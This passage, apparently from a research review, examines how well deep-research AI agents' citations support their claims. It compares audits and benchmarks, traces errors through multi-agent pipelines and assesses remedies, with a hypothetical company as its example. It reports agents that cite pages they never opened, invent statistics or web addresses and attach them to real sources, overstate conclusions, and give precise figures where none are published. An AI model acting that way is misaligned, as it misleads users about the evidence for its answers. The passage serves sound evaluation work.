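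Professional analysts' reports are not fully verifiable either. Haque and colleagues used a model to check the claims in firm A's own reports against the web. The model confirmed 76% of the claims, could not verify 19% and marked 5% as errors. Some of these errors came from rounding or conflicting sources. These figures aren't directly comparable with the agents' figures, because the professional reports often lack citations and the model could use any page it found.

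### The same agents under other measures

Agents look better on FACT, the citation measure in DeepResearch Bench. Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes how it now works. A model extracts each statement with its web address, removes repeated claims that cite the same address, and judges whether the text of the page supports the statement. Haque and colleagues list FACT scores for the four products that they tested:

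| Agent | Supported under FACT | Supported in the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 76–81% |
| Grok | 83.6% | 41–53% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 45–70% |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 83–86% |

OpenAI's agent ranks last under FACT but first in the company reports. The products may have changed between the two tests, but a reader can't assume that an agent ranks the same on company figures as on general research questions.

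Across all the systems in DeepResearch Bench, Rao and colleagues give a range of 78% to 94%. They point out that the measure assumes the cited pages can be retrieved. If it leaves out pages that do not open, it misses fabricated addresses. In their own test, about 13% of the addresses from Gemini's agent had probably never existed. Counting those as failures would lower the agent's score from 81% to about 71%, assuming fabricated addresses carry as many claims as real ones.

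Two other benchmarks publish citation scores that are easy to mistake for failure rates. *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks adapted from real requests to Perplexity. Experts wrote about 39 criteria for each task, including about 20 on facts the answer should state and 5 on citations, mainly to primary documents. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and some criteria carry more weight than others. The systems scored 42.1 to 64.6 out of 100 for citation quality and 39.7 to 67.9 for factual accuracy.

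An answer can lose points for citing a good news article when the expert wanted the original filing, so a citation score of 64.6 does not mean that 35.4% of the citations fail to support the facts. An answer also loses accuracy points for leaving out a required fact. The tasks are unusually hard because Zhong and colleagues started from requests where users had been unhappy with the answer. Perplexity built the benchmark, and its own agent came first. Changing the judge model moved the overall scores by 17 to 27 points.

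The most recent scores are of the same kind. In September 2026, Meituan tested current products on ResearchRubrics, which has 101 tasks with criteria written by experts. Claude's deep-research product, running on Opus 5, scored 67.3 for citation quality. Meituan's own system scored 65.0, ChatGPT's with GPT-5.6 Sol 64.4, and Gemini's with Gemini 3.7 Flash 32.7. Citations evidently remain a weakness in newer agents, but these scores don't show how many cited pages lack the fact.

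### Why the rates differ so much

The audits that do give failure rates differ in almost every part of their design. For systems with web search, they found the following:

| Audit | What it counts | Type of task | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Web addresses that do not open | Research questions | 5–18% |
| FACT | Statements with a cited address | Research reports | 6–22% |
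| Haque and colleagues | Single claims, mostly numbers | Company reports | 14–59% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentences paired with a cited page | Research reports, eleven commercial models | 23–61% |
| Fan and colleagues | Single claims with a source | Law, research and medicine | 29–53% |

The rules alone can produce a spread as wide as this. The Vellmark agent gave seven values, each with a citation, and its failure rate depends on how an auditor counts:

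| Rule | What fails | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every value must be on its cited page | Headcount, chief executive | 2 of 7, or 29% |
| The same, leaving out pages that do not open | Headcount | 1 of 6, or 17% |
| Only a contradiction is a failure | Nothing | 0 of 7, or 0% |
| A new search decides whether the value is true | Headquarters | 1 of 7, or 14% |
| The seven facts form one paragraph, with only the product page cited at the end | Everything except the main product | 6 of 7, or 86% |

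The last line is an extreme case of the assignment rule that Onweller and colleagues use. The rule is reasonable for a paragraph that summarises one source, but harsh on an agent that writes several sentences from different pages and cites only the last. Fan and colleagues avoid the problem by including only claims that come with a reference, so their rate doesn't cover claims without one.

The failure rate also depends on whether an audit checks whole sentences or single claims. A sentence may contain a name, a date and a number, and it can fail if the source lacks just one of them. Checking a report by sentence will therefore tend to give a higher failure rate than checking the same report by claim.

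Onweller, Fan, Haque and their colleagues all count a fact as a failure if the cited page doesn't contain it, even if the fact is true. Laboratories usually report errors in the text instead, and that rate can be low even when many citations point to the wrong page. For example, a 2025 chart from OpenAI shows hallucination rates of 0.6% to 5.7% for five of its reasoning models with browsing on. The tests were FActScore and LongFact, which ask for long answers on topics that Fan and colleagues describe as extensively documented on the web.

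Pages that block software or change over time also create differences between the studies' results. Onweller and colleagues count a link as failed if the site has a paywall or blocks automated visitors. Rao and colleagues leave out addresses that return a "forbidden" error, because 99.7% of those they checked in a browser were live. Haque and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, which explains why Gemini's support rate appears to fall from 70% in one layout to 45% in the other. Among the claims the checker could settle, the rate was 80% in the first layout and 79% in the second. Fan and colleagues excluded Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links it returned.

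Failure rates vary by task even under the same rules. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking failed on 36% of legal claims and 53% of research claims. Half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and the web has little information about such papers beyond the papers themselves.

### Short facts and long reports

None of these audits tests a plain lookup of several facts about one company. Most examine prose, in which a model combines sources and draws conclusions that no single page states. Haque and colleagues' numeric claims are the most like table cells, because each ties a value to a named company and usually to a date. WANDR's format is closer to a plain lookup, but its failure rate for excerpts also counts excerpts that are only too short.

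A table with a citation in every cell removes one source of failure, since nobody has to guess which sentence a citation belongs to. A lookup also needs less searching than a long report. In the search-depth experiment, both models passed about 80% of the time with two tool calls, and a simple request may need close to that few. But when the fact is an exact figure, a page that only roughly agrees is unlikely to count as support.

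On short questions about well-known facts, models with search are nearly always right. Fan and colleagues cite a result in which GPT-5 Thinking with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. That is close to the ceiling, because about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are wrong. The score doesn't cover the links provided with the answers.

Obscure entities are harder. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions about little-known artworks and papers, some real and some invented. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and gave wrong answers more often when it was real. The researchers suggest that models are more willing to guess about a real item because they have usually seen some trace of it. Vellmark would be in the same position, since it is a real company with just enough web presence for a model to produce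 a plausible headcount and cite the home page for it.

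## At which step do errors enter, and what reduces them?

The agent gave the right headcount for Vellmark, but the home page it cited does not contain the figure. Suppose the number came from a trade magazine interview in which the chief executive says the company employed 240 people in March, 30 of them at a plant in Poland. The figure then goes through four handovers before it reaches the user.

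| Handover | What passes on | What can go wrong with the headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Page to search excerpt | A few lines picked by the search engine | The excerpt stops before the number, or leaves out the month |
| Excerpt to note | An agent's summary of what it read | The note gives 210, or mixes in a figure from another page |
| Note to draft | The value in the answer | The writer drops the figure, or replaces it with one from memory |
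| Draft to citation | The address beside the value | The agent cites the home page instead of the interview |

An error can also be in the source before any of the four steps, as with the old address on the directory page. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tests this with credible but false documents and finds that they can lead to false conclusions in the final report.

### Citing pages without opening them

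A search tool usually returns a title, an address and a short excerpt for each result. The agent must make a separate request to read the page (*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, 2026). Agents often skip this request. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined the records of two models that had each written reports on 65 research questions. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). About two-thirds of each model's reports cited only pages the model never opened. Luna worked mostly from excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 100 words.

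An excerpt may well be enough for a single value. In OpenRouter's tests, Luna filled most WideSearch cells correctly from excerpts alone. But an excerpt tends to leave out qualifications, such as the month of the headcount or that it includes the Polish plant. Singha Roy and colleagues found a related fault, which they call smoothing, in all seven systems they tested. In smoothing, a report draws a stronger or broader conclusion than its sources justify.

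### Which agent makes the mistake?

Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these were the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench. The method takes a sentence that one agent wrote and compares it only with the material that this agent received. An agent that faithfully repeats an earlier agent's mistake therefore passes. A sentence that fails gets one of four labels:

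- **Hallucination:** the agent's inputs do not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the inputs support the sentence, but only with material that came without a citation.
- **Uncited output:** the agent had a citation for the information and dropped it.
- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence has a citation, but not every one it needs.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI-Q researcher agent wrote that PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release. The release gives the $1 billion figure but not the percentage, which came from other pages that the agent had read but did not cite. In another example, the orchestrator paraphrased a note on Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to shareholders and left out the link to the letter.

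Hirsch and colleagues sampled up to ten sentences per agent on each of 20 research questions. These are the shares with a mistake:

| Job | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying extracts from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarising several search results together | 62.0% | – | – |
| Planning | 22.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
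| Drafting chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents were reliable when they worked on one page at a time, and much less reliable when they combined several. The test for copied extracts was also easier, because it checked only whether they had lost necessary context when taken off the page.

The choice of model also matters. AI-Q uses a strong model as orchestrator and a small one as researcher, which may explain much of the gap between 30.9% and 70.8%. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and its orchestrator got nearly everything wrong. Hirsch and colleagues did not swap the models between roles, so their results can't separate the difficulty of a role from the ability of the model in it.

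### Which mistakes reach the reader?

Many notes never make it into the final report, so an agent's mistake rate does not show how much its mistakes harm the report. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also took each sentence in the finished reports whose citations failed to support it and worked backwards until they found an agent that had made a mistake.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of these errors began with the orchestrator and 14.8% with the researcher agents. In MS-Agent, 52.6% began with the orchestrator and the rest with the agent that drafts chapters. In TrajectoryKit, every error began with the orchestrator.

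The type of error varied just as much. About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and nearly all the rest were citation faults, where the information matched what the agent had received. Hallucinations made up about 11% of errors in MS-Agent but 95% in TrajectoryKit, whose orchestrator repeatedly attached a made-up statistic to a source that did not contain it. Oppo's AI team analysed about 1,000 reports and attributed nearly 20% of errors to invented content, according to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*. These percentages are shares of errors, so they do not show how many facts an agent invents.

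MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cite the internal identifier of a note, which means nothing to a reader, instead of the web page behind the note. This error is closer to a software bug than to a failure of research, and a program could replace each identifier with the right web page without using a language model.

The tracing method probably assigns too much blame to the orchestrator, because it works back from the report and stops at the first failing agent it finds. If a researcher agent made up Vellmark's headcount and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, the method would record only the orchestrator's mistake.

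Other errors passed through every step uncorrected. In one case, a search service's summary included the claim that a new US Space Force office would feed its tracking data into shared databases, but this was not in any of the retrieved pages. The researcher agent repeated the claim and added links to real articles. The orchestrator then repeated it with the links, so a reader would have seen a specific claim with three citations to real articles.

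Hirsch and colleagues had people label 50 AI-Q sentences by hand, and the automatic labels matched theirs 76% of the time, so the shares above are approximate. The method also leaves out table cells. A table with a link in every cell would avoid some of these faults, such as a dropped citation, but the agent would still turn several pages into one note.

### Errors across the whole research record

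*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined five commercial agents whose inner workings are not public and one open-source agent from Salesforce. The researchers split the agents' plans, searches and interim summaries into single claims and actions, relying on what the commercial agents display to users. They chose 75 of the 100 tasks in their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, because two other agents had done badly on them, and altered the other 25 so that no answer exists. The error rates are therefore higher than a user should expect on ordinary requests.

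Zhan and colleagues sort errors into four groups:

- **Grounding:** a claim does not match its sources. It counts as fabrication if nothing the agent retrieved supports it, and as misattribution if a retrieved page does but the cited one does not.
- **Noise:** the agent retrieved relevant evidence and did not use it.
- **Intent:** the agent's plan departs from the request or neglects part of it.
- **Propagation:** a later action builds on an earlier false claim.

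| Agent | Claims fabricated | Claims misattributed | Requirements neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | Not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% |

Four of the six agents have nearly the same total for grounding errors, 22% to 23%, but the mix of error types differs. OpenAI's agent made about twice as many fabricated claims, which have no retrieved support, as misattributed claims, which cite the wrong page. Perplexity's agent made slightly more misattributed claims than fabricated ones. A fabricated claim can still be true if the model reproduced it correctly from its training data.

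Neglected requirements are the closest equivalent to a missing cell. An agent that never plans a search for Vellmark's revenue will not find it at any later step.

The noise results suggest that agents are more likely to overlook facts that few passages repeat. Zhan and colleagues grouped retrieved passages by content and compared small groups with large ones of similar relevance. Among the most relevant quarter, the agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. An agent could therefore miss Vellmark's correct address in York if only one company filing gave it and a dozen directory passages gave Leeds.

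Zhan and colleagues also describe a domino effect, in which early errors cause later ones. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors linked to later ones occurred in the first third of the research. This is partly due to how the effect was measured, since an error in the last third has few later steps to affect. The links are also only possible dependencies, which the researchers inferred because one claim implied another. Actions based on a false claim made up only 0.2% to 1.8% of the total.

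The automatic checks agreed with the reference labels for 95.2% of claims on FEVER, a standard fact-checking test, and 87.3% on SciFact-Open, which uses scientific claims. The commercial agents may not have displayed every step they took, which is a greater source of uncertainty. If an agent read a page without showing it, a claim from that page would count as a fabrication.

### Is search or writing the weaker step?

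Several studies suggest that errors enter after the search. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compares the material seven models retrieved on 24 tasks with their reports. The reports failed to fully cover 47.0% of the required points that the retrieved material had fully covered. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026), whose tasks combine text and images, finds that many models score fairly well on the report as a whole but much worse on its citations, supporting claims and final answer.

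Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) take this view in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*. Their benchmark, KNOWS, has 110 tasks in which an agent searches the live web and then produces a Google document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Each task has an average of 24.6 checks, covering values, sources, structure, formatting and layout. The best agent, Perplexity's Comet browser running Claude Opus 4.7, passed about 65% of the checks on an average task but completed only three tasks, all of them documents. No agent completed a spreadsheet task.

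These results support the paper's title less clearly than one might expect. Comet passed about two-thirds of the checks on retrieved information, which is close to its overall rate. It did better on checks that require an exact match (83.2%) than on those that a judge model decides (68.9%) or that concern layout (65.2%), but these categories describe how the program checks the result, not the step at which the agent went wrong. A missing value fails the same check whether the agent never found it or found it and left it out of the answer. Some failures, such as an image in the wrong place, would not matter in a lookup.

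Other evidence suggests that errors enter during search. In WideSearch, Wong and colleagues traced whole missing columns to searches the agent never made. Gupta and colleagues describe agents that stop too early, and others that return too many answers, including ones with little support. On DRBencher, the main obstacle was retrieving an entity's properties. On BrowseComp-Plus, changing only the search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points, which could not happen if errors arose only in writing the answer.

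The two groups of studies differ in what they measure and in their tasks. Comparing an answer with a key exposes search failures that an audit of citations misses. Finding a hidden fact takes a long search but only a one-line answer, while a long report requires the writer to choose among hundreds of passages.

In a lookup, errors can enter both during the search and after it. Vellmark's revenue is missing because the search failed, while the wrong citation for the headcount arose after the search. How many facts an agent gets right therefore probably depends mainly on search, and how many a user can verify depends more on how the agent keeps its notes. This would fit the search-depth experiment by Onweller and colleagues, in which citations became less reliable as the agents made more searches.

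### Giving the writer better material

One remedy is to let the writer see the sources. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports on 61 questions with the full text of the documents they had originally cited, and with web search turned off. They also tried adding instructions to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence. A judge model scored the main conclusions from 1 to 5 for smoothing. These are the shares that scored 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially misleading:

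| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original search | 29% | 61% |
| Original search, with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents, with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each change alone helped a little, and the two together cut the share by more than half. The four conditions make it possible to compare the effects of the documents and the instructions, although supplying the documents also meant turning off search. The judge's threshold is rather uncertain, because a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored that high. But the same judge scored every condition, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than the individual percentages.

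This is an improvement in support, mainly for conclusions that combine several sources. A simple fact like a founding year is hard to overstate. A separate test is more relevant to completeness. The models revised their drafts without searching, and another model scored the results against points that experts expected to see. Revising with no extra material added 0.4 points out of 100 for Luna and 1.1 for Sonnet 5. With the full text of the cited documents, the gains were 4.1 and 9.7 points. The pages the models had cited evidently contained useful facts that the drafts left out. The revised reports were also more than twice as long as the drafts, so part of the gain may come from including more.

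Hirsch and colleagues tried two smaller changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they replaced the researcher agents' notes with extracts copied from the cited pages. In the other, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Sentences supported by their citations | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
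| Instruction about citations | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Both changes appear to improve support, and the reports' overall quality score hardly moved. The researchers tested each change separately on the same system, which isolates the cause well but does not establish the size of the effect. The gain of about five points could be due to chance, since each percentage has a standard error of about four points. The study did not measure whether the facts were true. Telling an agent to omit uncited information could also lower completeness, as deleting unsupported values did for Vellmark.

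*Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) found no clear benefit from a similar idea when it compared a system that ties every assertion to a 120-character extract with one in which a model criticises its own work. The hallucination rate was 21.7% with the extracts and 25.9% without them, but the samples of 38 and 34 were so small that a difference of this size would often occur by chance (*p* = 0.61). *EviGraph* (Chen, Mao and Que, 2026) separates searching from recording evidence. A model that stays fixed during training reads each page and returns the relevant passages word for word, which should at least keep a value together with its source.

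### Replacing only the writer

The experiment with ClaimProbe and ClaimWriter tests the writing step more directly because it replaced only the report writer. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and recall of necessary facts rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, so the new writer did not reduce unsupported claims merely by leaving facts out.

If the search results stay the same, a better writer can recover only facts already in them, so the higher recall suggests that the original writers were leaving out material they had, as in DRBench Pro. This is stronger evidence about the writing step than a comparison of two complete products, which may differ in their models, search engines and budgets.

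Cutting the error rate by a factor of 2.6 could mean a fall from 26% to 10% or from 2.6% to 1%, and the first matters far more to a user. A better writer can't supply Vellmark's revenue if no agent has opened the accounts, and if the Leeds address is the only one in its notes, nothing there suggests that the address might be wrong.

### Keeping a table of filled and empty cells

Table-as-Search, Web2BigTable and A-MapReduce organise the work around an explicit table of filled and empty cells. For Vellmark, the agent would start with eight empty cells and fill them as it searched. An empty "revenue" cell would show the agent what to look for next, even if earlier searches had filled the model's context with other text.

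SearchOS keeps a similar table, and its recall improved far more than its precision, which suggests that the table helps completeness most. But SearchOS also runs several agents in parallel and has a library of search methods, so comparing it with a simple agent does not isolate the table's effect.

Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating it in *PANINI-DR*. Their system divides a question into smaller ones, records how the answers depend on each other, and stores each finding with its evidence in a shared workspace. They compared it with a version that kept only prose notes and the researcher agents' reports. Both versions used the same model, the same limits and the same agent for checking findings. On 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the full system scored 58.0% and the notes-only version 41.3%. When both could also make a final attempt to answer from the evidence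 they had collected, they scored 73.3% and 56.7%.

This is an improvement in correctness, since the score depends on a correct final answer. The agents probably improved because they made better use of what they had learned. When they found a name that was not in the question and continued their research, they used that name in a later search 77% of the time with the workspace and 32% without it. But the comparison combines three changes (the plan, the stored findings and the ability to revise the plan), so it doesn't show how much a table alone would help.

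A table also has the drawback that a filled cell, such as "Leeds" for headquarters, looks finished even if it is wrong. Prose notes have this problem to a lesser degree. SearchOS can mark a cell as uncertain, but only after something has raised doubt about it.

### Checking a finding before using it again

Before a finding enters the workspace in PANINI-DR, a separate verifier agent checks whether the cited evidence supports it and rules out plausible alternatives. If not, the researcher agent gets an explanation and can try again up to five times. Turali and colleagues illustrate the verifier's purpose with a question about the age of the US president's wife when the Camp David Accords were signed. An agent that names Ronald Reagan instead of Jimmy Carter could calculate Reagan's wife's age correctly and still give a wrong answer.

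Turali and colleagues tested this step by removing the verifier and the checks that a finding has evidence attached, while keeping the workspace and search tools. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was 16.0 points higher with the verifier and checks than without them. The share of questions with a correct answer that could be recovered from the saved evidence was also 16.0 points higher, so by this rather loose measure, checking also improved how well the evidence supported the answers.

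The experiment measures the effect of the whole checking procedure, not of the verifier's judgment alone, because a rejection also triggers more research. The extra research seems important. Of 101 findings that the verifier accepted after an earlier rejection, 77 had a different answer or different sources. In one case, the verifier rejected an editor's surname, and the agent returned with the full name and the credits of both films in question.

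More computation does not fully explain PANINI-DR's lead over other systems. PANINI-DR scored 73.3%, while the next-best system, SLEUTH, scored 57.3% with a single run per question. Turali and colleagues also ran SLEUTH eight times per question and took the most common answer, which used slightly more computation than PANINI-DR. This raised SLEUTH's score to 64.7%, closing almost half the gap.

The results on other question sets are less impressive. On FRAMES, which asks questions that combine facts from several sources, PANINI-DR scored 79.1% and SLEUTH 77.2%. The gap was wider when only correct answers that could be recovered from saved evidence were counted, at 66.1% against 55.2%. For the remaining correct answers, the evidence was missing, incomplete or in a form that the matching program could not recognise, so some probably came from the model's memory. On MoNaCo, where many answers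 are lists, PANINI-DR came fifth of eight systems, with an F1 of 0.549 against 0.612 for the best. Its lists were the most precise, so omitted items must have lowered its score. A strict check may be part of the reason, but the ablation doesn't support this, because checking also helped on the subset of MoNaCo questions tested.

All these tests used one model, gpt-oss-120b, and fixed collections of documents. Allowing more verification did not consistently improve the answers. The gain may also be smaller in a lookup about one company, because most of Vellmark's attributes do not depend on one another. A wrong founding year, for example, would not misdirect the search for revenue. However, every other cell depends on the company's identity.

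## What happens when names are shared, sources conflict or a value is not published?

A profile can mix facts about different entities that share a name, even when each value is true and appears on a cited page. Suppose there are two companies called Vellmark, the balance maker in York and a shipping agent in Hull. If an agent takes the founding year from one and the chief executive from the other, checking each fact separately may not reveal the error.

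### True facts about two people

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives an example of a language model combining two men named Dick Hanley in one biography. The model wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man known for American football. Wikipedia supports both facts, so the biography gets a FActScore (the share of facts that a reference text supports) of 100%. Citations don't solve the problem, because each fact can be cited to a page that states it.

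Their corrected score, D-FActScore, takes the whole text into account. The scorer groups together all the facts that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the real person who best fits each group, and checks the group's facts against that person's page only:

D-FActScore = (facts supported by the page of their group's person) / (all facts in the text)

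Suppose an agent writes seven facts about Ines Marlow, of which four are true of Vellmark's founder and three of a rower with the same name. The FActScore is 7/7. A reader would assume that all seven are about one woman, so they form one group. The best match for that group is the founder, whose page supports only four of the facts, so the D-FActScore is 4/7, or 57%. If the agent had explained that two women share the name and kept their facts apart, the facts would form two groups and the D-FActScore would also be 7/7. In one of the paper's real examples, a biography of John Hemming that mixes three men has a FActScore of 100% and a D-FActScore of 71%.

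Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. They gave several models five retrieved passages per name and asked for a biography. Annotators then checked 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would distinguish | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
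| Tulu 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on the original metric but lower on the corrected one. It copied sentences accurately from the passages but merged different people into one. These models date from 2023, so their rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the original metric's flaw affects any method that checks facts one at a time.

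D-FActScore would still miss a serious error in a lookup, which is describing the wrong entity. It scores a profile against whichever person or company fits best, so a profile entirely about the shipping agent in Hull would score 100%, even if the user had asked about the balance maker. A lookup needs a scorer that is given the correct entity beforehand. Chiang and Lee also relied on Wikipedia having a separate page for each person, and they acknowledge that pages on the open web are harder to sort.

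The opposite mistake is to treat one entity as two because its name appears in two forms. Gupta and colleagues found this was common on DeepSearchQA, where it inflated lists and lowered precision.

### How a growing profile admits the wrong records

An agent may decide whether a new page is about the right company by comparing it with what it has already collected. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the size of that collection affects the decision. The test used records of suppliers that won French public contracts, where each company has a national identification number. The models saw names, cities and postcodes, but not the number.

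For each of 266 companies, the test gave a model between 1 and 16 verified records and one new record, and the model classified the new record as belonging to the same company or not. The new record was either genuine or came from a different company with a similar name. It stayed the same as the number of verified records grew, so any change in the answer came from the verified records. The two Claude models classified records for a random sample of 100 of the companies.

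| Model | False matches, 1 record shown | False matches, 16 shown | Genuine matches found, 1 shown | Genuine matches found, 16 shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 87.6% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.4% | 24.1% | 2.6% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5% | 24.5% | 11% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0% | 22.0% | 0% | 53% |

With longer profiles, the false match rate rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in the six open models. The models also recognised more genuine records, but most of the change came from accepting more records of both kinds. They became only slightly better at telling the two apart. The chance that an open model rated a random genuine record above a random false one rose by 0.05 to 0.08. When Han and colleagues made Qwen2.5-32B stricter, so that its false match rate with 16 records shown fell back to the rate with one, it found only 10.7% of genuine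 records, against 18.0% with one record shown.

Different records may cause false matches because each adds another city, legal form or word in the name that an unrelated entity could share. Prompt length does not explain them, since repeating one record 16 times lowered the false match rate in five of the six open models.

Accepting one wrong record also makes an agent more likely to accept another from the same source. With four verified records in the profile, Qwen2.5-32B accepted a record from a particular outside company 30.8% of the time. The rate rose to 55.1% when another record from that company had already replaced one of the four. A research agent that has taken one fact from the shipping agent in Hull may therefore be more likely to accept the next page about that firm.

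False matches did not increase with profile size for Czech and Bulgarian companies whose records included a full address, because one record was usually enough to identify the company. For French companies, false matches still increased with profile size after street addresses were added to the records. A wrong record already in the profile remained a problem in all three countries.

Telling the models to look for evidence of a different company didn't reliably help, and it raised the false match rate in two of them. Setting a stricter threshold with labelled examples worked better. With that threshold, five models found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many genuine matches as when matching against a single record, with no detectable loss of precision. A user of a commercial agent can't set such a threshold, but can supply a registration number or full address at the start and ask the agent to check every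 page against it. The experiment used short records and yes-or-no questions, so the effect could be larger or smaller when an agent reads whole web pages.

### When sources disagree or give no value

Even if every page is about the right company, the pages may give different values or all omit the value. The DeepWeb-Bench benchmark by Xie and colleagues tests both situations. Its 100 eight-by-eight tables (6,400 cells) cover six groups of industries.

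The key for each cell contains a precise value, a range or "not available", and notes whether the sources agree, disagree or amount to only one. It also assigns each source to one of four levels:

- **T1:** company filings, official disclosures and final regulatory rules
- **T2:** research firms with published methods, and formal industry or statistical datasets
- **T3:** reputable news media and analysts' reports
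- **T4:** blogs, forums and other unverified sources

The key relies on T1 and T2 sources wherever they exist. The levels describe where a number was published and do not guarantee that it is right. They also have no direct effect on an agent's grade, which depends on its answer and its explanation:

| Entry in the key | Full marks (1) | Half marks (0.5) | No marks (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise value | Within 10%, or within 2 points for a percentage | Right sign and direction, but too far off | Wrong sign or direction |
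| Range | A range that covers at least 80% of the key's range, with a method | Covers 30% to 80%, or gives no method | Covers less |
| Not available | "Not available", with a reason | A wide range, with a method | Any precise value |

There is also a grade of 0.25 for an attempt that is only marginally relevant.

One cell is for the profit margin on Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 chips, a figure Qualcomm does not publish. Qwen 3.6 Plus answered 52.3%, citing a blog post, and got no marks. DeepSeek V4 Flash estimated 40% to 55% and got half marks. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "not available" with a reason and got full marks. The three models had run similar searches, so their scores differed because of how they treated the lack of good evidence. If the blog post does contain the 52.3% figure, a check that only compares values with cited pages would pass Qwen's answer.

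Another cell is for the change in the average price of a car from the Chinese maker XPeng over a year. Two authoritative sources define the price differently, so the key is a range, from a fall of 8% to a fall of 3%. MiniMax M2.7 read both sources, reported only the higher figure, and scored zero. An agent that finds Vellmark in Leeds on one page and in York on another should report both addresses with their dates, or explain why it chose one.

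### Why retrieval looks like a small part of the problem

Xie and colleagues tested nine models with a limit of 200 tool calls and 30 minutes per task. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 33.37%. The score includes partial marks, so it is not the share of cells the model got right. In the table, "lookup" cells ask for a value given in a primary document, and "calibration" cells test how a model handles conflicting or missing evidence.

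| Model | All cells | Lookup cells | Calibration cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.37% | 37.84% | 34.16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.84% | 36.52% | 31.14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.68% | 32.89% | 29.77% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16.79% | 26.21% | 16.39% |
| Average of all nine | 27.17% | 32.83% | 27.73% |

Two annotators also sorted 500 failed cells by cause:

| Cause | Top four models | Other five models |
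|---|---|---|
| Gave a precise value where the key has a range or "not available" | 22% | 38% |
| Chose between conflicting sources without saying so | 18% | 14% |
| Found the inputs but calculated wrongly | 31% | 24% |
| Answered a different question from the one asked | 15% | 12% |
| Failed to find an authoritative public source | 14% | 12% |

Every model had instructions in its prompt not to invent precision and to flag any number it could not verify. Unjustified precision was still the most common cause of failure among the weaker models and the second most common among the stronger ones.

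Xie and colleagues conclude that retrieval is not the bottleneck because it explains only 12% to 14% of failures. They attribute over 70% to faulty calculation and poor calibration, but the total is that high only if it includes cases where a model chose between sources without saying so. Their conclusion about retrieval doesn't follow for plain lookups, because only one cell in eight is a lookup. Half of the cells require a calculation from several numbers, and another quarter require reasoning about a scenario or a forecast. A model can find every input for these cells and still fail, so search failures would be a small share of the total even if they were the main problem in lookups.

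Finding stated values does not appear to be easy, since the average score on lookup cells was only about seven points higher than on calculation cells. Low effort may be part of the reason. The models averaged 25 to 42 tool calls per task, less than one for each of the 64 cells. An agent asked for eight facts about one company could easily search more per fact. Average scores also varied widely by industry, from 15% for mortgage investment trusts to 83% for luxury goods, where company filings are plentiful and uniform.

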